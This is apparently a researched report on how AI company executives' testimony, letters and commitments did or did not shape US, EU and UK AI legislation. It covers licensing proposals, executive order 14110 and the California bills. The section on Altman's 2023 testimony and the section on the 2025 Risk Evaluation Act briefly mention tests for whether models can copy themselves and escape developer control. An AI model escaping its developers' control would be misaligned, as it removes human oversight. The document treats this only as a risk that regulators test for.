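# What public statements by AI executives have changed in legislation

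## How company statements reach a law, and how to test whether they changed it

Since 2023, the heads of AI companies have testified to legislatures, signed open letters, published policy essays, answered government consultations and written to lawmakers about particular clauses. They may ask a legislature to keep one duty and drop another in the same letter. Some companies have also drafted bills. Over the same years, the US federal government, several US states and the European Union wrote rules for AI, and some of those rules resemble what companies had asked for. It is harder to show that a company's request caused the wording, because many people lobby on a bill at once and much of the lobbying happens in private.

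### The vocabulary of the bills

Most of the disputed clauses concern a small number of very capable systems. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Because "most capable" is imprecise, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The text, available in the online archive of AI laws AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts later fine-tuning toward the total and reserves the heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Because AI models keep becoming more capable, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.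 The EU AI Act uses a broader term, general-purpose AI model, for a model that can do many different tasks and that firms can build into many products.

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote these voluntarily. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as turning voluntary commitments into ones the state can enforce. These developers must also disclose how far third-party evaluators, or auditors, took part in their risk assessments. Such evaluators are outside bodies that check a developer's models or practices, and the law doesn't require developers to hire them.

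Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority about specified safety failures within a set time, and much of the argument is over how long that time should be. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Pre-harm enforcement lets a public authority act against a developer before any damage has occurred. Anthropic (2024) objected to it in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have let the state sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate safety plan. The company wanted developers to decide what their plans contained, and a poor plan to count against them in court after a catastrophe. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. It could replace many sets of state rules with one federal set, or remove state duties without replacing them. The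 law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California enacted SB 53.

### Where outside words enter a text

Company statements reach the US Congress most visibly through hearings, but a hearing alone does not change a bill. Invited witnesses give short oral remarks, submit a longer written statement and answer members' questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Committee members and staff also collect views in informal briefings, and a bill can advance without any hearing.

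A committee changes a bill's text at the markup, the meeting where members propose amendments and vote on them. A company cannot offer an amendment there, so it needs a member to do so. The starting text matters a great deal because every provision in it stays unless a member proposes a change and wins a majority for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the House of Representatives* (2025) explains. The chair may also bring a substitute for the entire bill that reflects earlier negotiations, and the public then sees the new text but not the bargaining behind it.

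State legislatures have similar stages, and California's legislative staff write public analyses of a bill as it advances. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) uses such analyses to follow a California bill requiring disclosure of training data. Opponents complained that the bill's definitions were vague and its protection for trade secrets was weak. Committee amendments then reduced the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary".

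A governor who can veto a bill can also bargain over its contents. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) describes New York's settled practice for doing this, the chapter amendment. The governor, the sponsors and the legislative leaders agree on changes behind closed doors. The governor then signs the original bill with a memo outlining the changes, and the legislature passes a second bill in its next session to make them. Governor Kathy Hochul had amended about one in seven of the bills sent to her. After the New York Farm Bureau, an industry group, raised concerns about a ban on certain pesticides, Hochul's office negotiated a waiver for farmers, and the group's president thanked her publicly. Changes that companies win in one state can also reach a bill in another. Hochul opened talks on New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, with a proposal copied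 almost word for word from California's SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Anything companies had won in California therefore entered the New York talks without their having to ask again.

Executive orders, the president's written directives, need no vote. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) describes the usual process. An official writes a draft, and the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to interested agencies, commonly for three rounds of comments. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality before it goes to the president. Nothing enforces this sequence, and presidents have issued significant orders without it. A company's words get into an order if an official or adviser puts them there. Outsiders can't compare the signed order with an earlier version unless somebody leaks or releases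 a draft.

Federal agencies also ask the public for written views. An agency that proposes a binding rule must consider the comments it receives, and anyone can compare the proposal with the final rule. A request for information often comes before any draft exists. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which gathered ideas for the Trump administration's AI policy, required respondents to state that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that collected the responses, posted 10,068 of them. Readers can search the resulting plan for a company's phrases, but its drafters did not have to say where a phrase came from.

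In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on an identical text. They usually settle it in trilogues, closed negotiations among the three institutions. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 trilogues between 2019 and 2024. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the provisional compromise. They revise the fourth column constantly, and late changes appear there. Companies don't take part in the negotiations, so they have to work through one of the institutions or a national government. The agreed text usually becomes law without substantial amendment.

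### Which channels leave a record

Testimony is the best documented channel. The U.S. House of Representatives' *In Committee* says that House committees let people inspect hearing transcripts and frequently print them. Open letters, essays and published comments are also dated and public, but open letters and essays often argue for a goal without proposing legislative text, so they may persuade a legislator even if none of their wording appears in the bill.

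The private channels are meetings, unpublished position papers and draft text passed to a legislator's staff, and records of them are incomplete. A journalist says in the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* that the handover of a model bill is almost never reported. Private papers can become evidence later if somebody obtains them. *Beholden to lobbies?* (Fraczek 2013) reports a claim by the online platform LobbyPlag that members of the European Parliament sometimes pasted text directly from lobby proposals during the EU's data-protection reform. Trilogue papers are partly public. The Parliament publishes its negotiating mandates, and EU courts have held that institutions must justify any refusal to release the column documents, but Del Monte reports that these remain scattered across databases and hard to trace.

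Some official summaries of feedback leave out who gave it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened, drew more than 60 submissions on its draft, at least a quarter of them from industry. The report summarises that feedback without attributing it to individual contributors, so readers cannot tell from the summary which company asked for what.

The support-if-amended letter, a formal offer to a legislator to support a bill if listed changes are made, is the most useful document for tracing influence because it has a date, an addressee and specific demands. In July 2024, Anthropic sent one to the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, listing the sections it wanted deleted or narrowed. One request was for 15 days, rather than 72 hours, to report an incident.

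### Four tests of influence

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) compares three methods. Process-tracing follows each step from a group's request to the decision. Studies of attributed influence ask participants and observers which groups had influence. Studies of preference attainment compare the outcome with what each group wanted. Dür finds that process-tracing tends to understate influence, because closed meetings hide some of the steps, and that preference attainment tends to overstate it, because a group may get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its lobbying. He recommends combining methods, and the four tests that follow do this for a single clause of a law.

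1. The request came before the change. The relevant date is that of the first draft with the new wording, which may be earlier than the public amendment. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 quotes "A Right to Warn", an open letter by current and former OpenAI employees, and presents the bill as strengthening the obligations the letter calls weak. The letter dates from June 2024, and Senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February. It may have helped the case for the bill, but it cannot have prompted it.

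2. The new wording matches the request. An unusual phrase or an exact number is better evidence than a shared idea. Even identical language can have an innocent source: the National Press Foundation gives the example of opioid bills, most of which include the same standardised definition. A match also falls well short of proving regulatory capture, the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

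3. A drafter or an official document credits the request. Dür warns that lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their influence and decision makers have reasons to deny it, so a legislator's reluctant admission is worth more than a company's boast. Official acknowledgement can also be a formality. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

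4. Rival explanations are weaker. Other lobbyists, public opinion, expert advice or the legislator's own plans may account for the same words. SB 1047 had critics in Washington as well as in the industry: the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter recalling objections that members of Congress had sent to Newsom before the bill left committee in August. Existing practice is another rival. The findings at the head of SB 53 observe that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks, and a legislator can copy what companies do without receiving a request from any of them.

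Only the first test can rule out a request as the cause of a change. The others raise or lower confidence, and a strong result on one does not make up for a failure on another. A public letter that came too late to affect a law may repeat what the company said privately months before, so the company could still have influenced the law.

### Outcomes, and two common mistakes

A request is adopted when the bill contains what the company asked for, and partly adopted when the bill contains only some of it or a weaker form. Anthropic's request on pre-harm enforcement in SB 1047, for example, was partly adopted. In August 2024, after the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote that this enforcement was "substantially narrower", but that the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. Neither label by itself establishes that the request caused the change.

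A provision is "watered down" when its duty, scope, penalty or enforcement becomes weaker between two versions. Saying that this happened "at a company's request" is a causal claim and requires the four tests. A measure is "defeated" when it is voted down, vetoed or never taken up. This happens to measures that companies supported as well as ones they opposed, so the label has to come with the company's position. "No trace" means that neither the text nor the official record shows any sign of the request, though the company may still have had influence in private.

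A company's support for a bill doesn't show that the company shaped it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but the California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. A company may back a finished bill because it already does what the bill requires, or because it expects something stricter if the bill fails. Conditional support is more informative because anyone can check the later text against the company's stated conditions. Anthropic promised to support SB 1047 if the legislature made all the changes it requested, and said it might or might not support the bill if the legislature made only some.

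The other mistake is to count only the words that companies add. Blocking a law leaves less evidence, because a bill that dies early has no final wording to compare with a company's request. In Congress, the committee chair decides which bills get attention. Many get none, and the chair need not publish a reason. Some proposals are never written down because officials expect resistance. Dür points out that a study that draws its cases from the Commission's published proposals misses those that lobbyists stopped beforehand, and so underestimates influence. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) notes how little is known about groups that get their way without active lobbying. Even when a law moves against a company, the company can have had an effect by preventing something worse.

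### An invented example

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill on February 10 with this clause:

> A developer shall retain a third-party evaluator each year and shall publish the evaluator's full report.

On March 4 an imaginary company, Larkfield, writes to the senator. It asks for an evaluation every two years, and it asks that developers publish "a summary of the evaluator's findings, omitting trade secrets". On April 10 the senator amends the clause:

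> A developer shall retain a third-party evaluator each year and shall publish a summary of the evaluator's findings, omitting trade secrets.

The letter came five weeks before the amendment, so it passes the first test, provided no earlier draft already had the new words. The amendment closely matches Larkfield's wording, with nine consecutive words the same. Disclosure laws routinely protect trade secrets, but the rest of the phrase is less common. The evidence that the committee credited Larkfield is weaker, because in its analysis the committee says only that the amendment "responds to developers' concerns" and doesn't name anyone.

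The fourth test is the most difficult. A trade association had written on February 20 to oppose publication of full reports, and the senator had told a reporter at the bill's introduction that the publication clause would probably change. Larkfield very likely supplied the wording, but it is much less certain that it caused the weakening, since the senator might have settled on some kind of summary anyway. Larkfield's request was partly adopted, because the yearly evaluation stayed. The publication duty was weakened, but the claim that this happened "at Larkfield's request" would need more evidence, such as an email in which the senator's staff said they had meant to keep the full report until the letter arrived. The claim that Larkfield supplied the wording would also be weaker if the trade association's letter contained the same nine words.

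## The testimony and open letter of 2023, and the proposal for a licensing agency

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He asked Congress to license the most powerful AI models. In September, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a plan for a licensing regime. Congress never enacted it, and in 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

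### What Altman asked for

Altman's request became more specific during the day. In his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. He also wanted internal and external testing before release, and a process for many kinds of experts to keep the safety standards current. The statement did not propose a new agency.

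The agency came up during questioning, which Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, recorded for the news site Tech Policy Press. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside Altman, said the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. Senator Lindsey Graham then compared AI to nuclear power and asked Altman whether an agency should license it. Altman agreed, adding that OpenAI had already been calling for licences. Graham said the agency should be able to take a licence away. Later in the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness which two or three rules they would impose if they ruled for a day, and Altman gave three:

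1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. It could withdraw the licence and would enforce safety standards.
2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have to pass them before deployment.
3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether the model met the standards.

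The licence, the testing before release and the use of outside experts had a basis in Altman's prepared statement, but the agency and the power to revoke a licence did not. Marcus and Graham had raised those ideas earlier that morning, so the senators helped shape the request.

Altman wanted the licence to cover few companies. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law should define what it regulated, Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that existing models did not need licensing, which was meant for more powerful future systems.

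### The other witnesses, and Amodei's requests in July

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and the third witness in May, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and to rely on existing regulators. When Graham pressed her, she acknowledged that some tools might need a licence, and she later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. Marcus went further than Altman in some respects. He proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms. He also proposed an agency that could recall products after release, and warned that regulatory capture could produce rules that only large firms could afford to meet.

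Hawley shared that worry, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they regulate. He asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI developers. Altman replied that he thought people already could.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei (2023) made three recommendations in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. The first was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, and to hold frontier developers to strict cybersecurity standards. The second was to create a testing and auditing regime. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release, and tests for national security risks would come first. The third was to spend public money on research into how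 to measure AI systems, because the science of testing them was immature. He suggested that NIST, the federal standards agency, oversee the work.

Amodei wanted legislation to go beyond the voluntary commitments AI companies had made at the White House four days earlier. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He did not call for licensing, but a second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records that Bengio did and that Russell endorsed the idea. Under questioning, Amodei also supported a way to recall models that turn out to be unsafe, which Russell had proposed in his opening statement, and a duty to report incidents, which Blumenthal had suggested.

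### What reached the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The two senators released their framework in early September 2023, and Senator Blumenthal's office published the original. The framework is a short list of principles under five headings. It contains no legislative text, so a comparison can show which ideas the senators accepted but not how a statute would have worded them. The first heading calls for a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body.

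| Request | Who made it | Framework of September 2023 | Outcome in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency that licenses models above a capability threshold | Altman | An independent body licenses developers of models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses | Adopted, with a wider scope |
| Models must pass safety tests before release | Altman and Amodei | Licence holders must maintain a testing programme, with no stated pass mark | Partly adopted |
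| Audits by independent experts | Altman | The oversight body may audit companies that seek licences | Partly adopted |
| NIST oversees testing | Amodei | A separate oversight body does so | No trace |
| A secure supply chain, including cybersecurity standards | Amodei | Export controls on models and hardware, with no cybersecurity standards | Partly adopted |
| Public money for research on measurement | Amodei | Nothing | No trace |

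The senators' framework would require licences for more models than Altman had proposed. He had said that licensing was for systems more powerful than those of the day, but the framework lists GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as an example of a model that needs a licence. It would also cover models used in risky situations, such as facial recognition, which is closer to Montgomery's approach than to Altman's. The framework is weaker on testing, because a company could satisfy it by running tests, whereas Altman and Amodei had both said that a model should have to pass them.

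The clearest match in wording is with Microsoft, whose phrase "safety brake" the senators kept but applied to a different duty. In July, Blumenthal asked Amodei about a requirement to be able to shut down an AI system, which Blumenthal said Microsoft called a safety brake. The framework would require "safety brakes" for companies that use AI in high-risk situations, and the examples it gives are notice that AI is making a decision and a right to human review.

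### What the senators already had in mind

Blumenthal proposed much of the framework in his opening remarks on 16 May, before anyone had testified. He called for companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, and for limits on some uses and liability for harm. All of this appears in the framework in some form. The private right to sue matches Hawley's proposal, and the conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff address the fear of regulatory capture that Hawley and Marcus had expressed.

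The idea of a federal regulator also predated the hearing. Senator Peter Welch told the hearing that he had introduced a bill for an independent digital commission the year before, when he was in the House, and that he and Senator Michael Bennet would reintroduce it. The law firm Pillsbury counts Welch among at least four senators who supported an AI agency at the hearing, and describes their positions as echoing Altman's testimony, but Welch had proposed his commission before Altman testified. People outside the industry were also proposing licences. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

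Licensing is harder to explain without the hearings. Blumenthal didn't include it in his opening list in May, and later in that hearing he warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientific expertise. In July he said he had concluded that some kind of regulatory agency was necessary, and he listed a licensing regime first among the standards on which he saw bipartisan agreement forming. He didn't credit Altman by name, though, and Graham, Marcus and Bengio had all argued for licences or a safety review.

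Altman's request therefore came before the framework and matches it in substance, but its wording is too general to trace the framework to him. The request probably mattered most because it came from the chief executive of an AI company. Senator Dick Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to plead for regulation. After that, opponents of a licence would have found it harder to call the idea hostile to the industry.

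Blumenthal gave witnesses more explicit credit for a narrower bill, which would deny AI the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He said in July that he and Hawley had introduced it because panelists had told them Section 230 should not apply to AI. Even here the witnesses' influence is doubtful. Altman had said in May that Section 230 was not the right framework for AI, but Blumenthal had favoured abolishing the law some 15 years earlier, and Hawley had remarked during the hearing that excluding AI from it would be easy.

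### Why no licensing law followed

Blumenthal told a hearing on 12 September that he hoped to have legislation by the end of the year. He had circulated the framework for comment and was encouraged by the response and by talks with industry leaders, including Microsoft's president Brad Smith, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) also reports his hope for a "detailed legislative proposal" by then. The year ended without one, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still listed the framework as a proposal a year after its release. By the definitions used here, this was a defeat for the licensing proposal, which OpenAI had supported.

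The licensing proposal faced several obstacles. The senators agreed on the need for rules more than on their design. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, Kennedy was unsure about reviewing products before release, and Hawley preferred lawsuits. The Senate's leaders did not draft a bill to settle these differences. A group of four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer issued a framework, but it left most of the drafting to committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported. In January 2025 the Republicans took control of the Senate, and Blumenthal lost his chairmanship. Companies may have lobbied against a licence in private, but the hearings and the framework contain no sign of it.

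Blumenthal and Hawley later wrote bills that used parts of the framework. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act relies on lawsuits over the use of people's data and creative work. Blumenthal said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, published by Senator Hawley's office, that consumers needed their own legal tools and should not have to rely on government enforcement alone.

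Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 is closer to what Altman and Amodei had requested. Before deployment, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems for tests of whether people could weaponise them or lose control of them, and would face penalties for refusing. The Energy Department would use the results to advise on future regulation, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The bill strongly resembles the proposals in the 2023 testimony, but many researchers and officials had proposed similar tests in the two years between them.

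Other senators chose a standards body without licensing powers. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026) describes a bill to authorise the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The bill is closer to Amodei's suggestion of using NIST than to the agency Altman proposed, although it is also meant to speed up innovation. In talks during 2026, senators again discussed a federal power to block models.

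### Altman's testimony of May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at the Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy the EU with a heavy-handed system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". The EU AI Act does not actually require developers of general-purpose AI models to obtain approval before release. Altman's answer still conflicts with his 2023 advice that an agency should license powerful models and that each model should pass tests before deployment.

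Altman's explanation was that some policy is good but can easily go too far, and that he had become more afraid of this as he learned more. He also described the American lead over China as small. He had already raised this concern in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American companies enough for China or another country to overtake them. His 2023 proposal was limited to future systems, but that does little to reconcile the two positions, since OpenAI's models were far more capable in 2025 than in 2023.

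Critics of the industry read the change as opportunism. They argue that asking for licensing in 2023 earned OpenAI goodwill and committed it to little, because Congress was unlikely to enact it, and that the company dropped the idea when the new administration turned against regulation. At the end of the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal had described a general pattern in which industries tell Congress they favour rules and then object to every actual rule, though he said he believed these witnesses were different.

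The public record is consistent with either a change of mind or a change of tactics. Altman's 2025 testimony against prior approval could not have stopped the licensing framework, which had stalled well before then. OpenAI could have privately withdrawn its support before he testified, but the two hearings alone would not reveal that.

### The one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's first testimony, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it with hundreds of researchers and public figures.

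An earlier open letter, which the Future of Life Institute organised in March, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hawley asked the witnesses about this proposal on 16 May. Altman rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred safety standards, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, said he supported its spirit more than its literal terms. Blumenthal and Booker both dismissed a pause as unrealistic. The May statement avoided such a rejection because it made no specific request, but this also means there is no particular clause to look for in a law.

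Amodei cited the statement in his Senate testimony that July, but wrote that long-term risks were hard to address through policy and that it might be best to approach them indirectly by working on more immediate dangers. Blumenthal spoke of human extinction in his opening remarks at the same hearing, but he had already raised the subject with Altman two weeks before the statement was published, when he quoted an old remark of Altman's about superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The framework that Blumenthal and Hawley released in September does not mention extinction.

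Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the statement out in her State of the Union speech in September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Her speech is evidence that the statement reached the head of the institution that proposes EU law, but not that it changed the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, and committees of the European Parliament voted on 11 May 2023, before the statement appeared, to add duties for developers of large general models.

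The statement's strongest link to an institution is in the United Kingdom. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it on 26 October 2023, in the speech announcing the AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that his government had announced in April with £100 million, a month before the statement. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with Altman, Amodei and Hassabis at a meeting on 24 May. The statement may have helped him justify the institute and turn the taskforce towards safety, but his private talks with the same executives could have had the same effect, and the statement did not ask for an institute. The statement left no identifiable wording in legislation in Washington, Brussels or London.

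### Did the hearings change how senators thought?

Testimony can also change legislators' assumptions, even when it supplies no text for a bill. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied this effect in the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings covered general rules, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote memos on recurring understandings of AI.

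She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often invoked and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, including cures for diseases and help with climate change. The second was that its development is inevitable. The third, which she calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building a technology that serves the country's values and interests. In her view, these assumptions made present harms, such as discrimination and environmental damage, seem less important and strong limits on companies seem impossible or un-American.

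The study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms. In July, for example, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's uses, with fewer qualifications than Altman had given in May. The study is weaker evidence that the senators learned these terms from the executives, because Leach did not compare their views before and after the hearings, and in some of her own examples the senator spoke first. Durbin called AI's potential "enormous" in his opening statement in May 2023, before any witness had spoken. Booker said that the genie could not go back into the bottle, and Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image four months later.

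She also writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and gives its share as ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists 21 people, only about half of whom had current ties to the industry.

A belief in inevitability also did not stop the subcommittee from proposing strong rules. At the July hearing where Blumenthal said a pause was not going to happen, he also called for a licensing regime, and in September he and Hawley proposed an oversight body with the authority to run one. These proposals count against Leach's conclusion, based on the remark about a pause, that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power.

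## Voluntary commitments and Biden's 2023 executive order

On 21 July 2023, while Blumenthal and Hawley were still working on their framework, President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which addressed some of the same issues and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

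### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the commitments, grouped under safety, security and trust. On safety, the companies would have their own staff and outside experts "red-team" new models, or deliberately try to make them behave dangerously. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments. On security, they would reward outsiders who reported flaws and protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief could use the weights to run a copy of the model.

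In the four promises on trust, the companies said they would mark AI-made audio and images, for example with a watermark, and publish reports on what each new model can and cannot do. They also promised to study societal risks such as bias and to build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and everything else then on the market. The White House set no penalty for breaking any promise.

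Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Without that change, the commitments might never have covered any model from a company well behind OpenAI. Apple signed in July 2024.

### How the text came about

In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies and told them they were responsible for the safety of their technology. On 9 June, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, said in a podcast interview that the companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023). He said regulation could be slow and the government could not wait a year or two, Gulf News reported.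 The administration also consulted other governments, including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

Zients's remark is good evidence that officials and companies worked on the text together. No drafts are public, though, so outsiders can't tell who proposed or softened a given promise. OpenAI published the same text on its website, which shows that the company accepted the wording, though it may not have written it.

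### Which promises became duties

The administration was already planning an executive order when it announced the commitments, as shown in that day's White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. In September the White House (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Section 4 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) covers safety and security.

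| Promise of July 2023 | Section 4 of the order | Result in section 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Developers of the largest models must report their red-team results, and NIST must write testing guidelines | Reporting duty and agency task |
| Share information about risks | Developers must report to the government, but need not share anything with each other | Reporting duty, in part |
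| Protect model weights | Developers must report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Reporting duty |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | No duty for companies | Disappeared |
| Mark AI-made audio and images | The Commerce Department must study the methods and write guidance | Agency task |
| Publish reports on new models | No duty to publish | Disappeared |
| Study societal risks | No duty for companies | Disappeared |
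| Build AI for major social problems | No duty for companies | Disappeared |

The companies had promised to test their models and protect the weights, but the order's binding reporting duties only required developers to tell the government what tests and protections they had. Until NIST finished its guidelines, developers had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain risks, but the order did not require them to do any.

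The executive order's wording matches the July commitments most closely in its list of those risks. In July the companies had promised to pay particular attention to five areas: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools, its capacity to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The order named the first four in the same sequence and left out the fifth. Its drafters probably worked from the July list or from an earlier document on which that list was based. It's unclear who first wrote the list. Altman had proposed a test for self-copying in May, but White House staff could equally have drawn up the list and presented it to the companies.

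The order also went beyond the commitments. It applied to any company developing such models, whether or not it had signed, and required the owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power.

### The reporting duty and its threshold

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Because a developer may not know in advance whether a model will be that capable, the order also set a compute threshold, which applied until Commerce defined its own. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The threshold for a computing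 cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had passed none on frontier models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The reports' stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Developers had to supply information but did not need permission to train or release a model, so the requirement was much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed in May. GZERO Media's *Biden plays big brother for AI* later reported that the administration was preparing rules to carry it out.

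No publicly known model exceeded the general threshold of 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists an estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, roughly a fifth of the threshold. In early 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* found no general model above the threshold and one model that appeared to exceed the lower biological threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found that nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) still reported no known model above it in February 2025, after the order's revocation. Companies may nonetheless have filed reports, because the reporting duty also covered planned training.

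Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, put the cost of a run of that size at about $100 million and thought that very few American companies had spent that much on a single run. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the few companies likely to reach the threshold.

### Where the number came from

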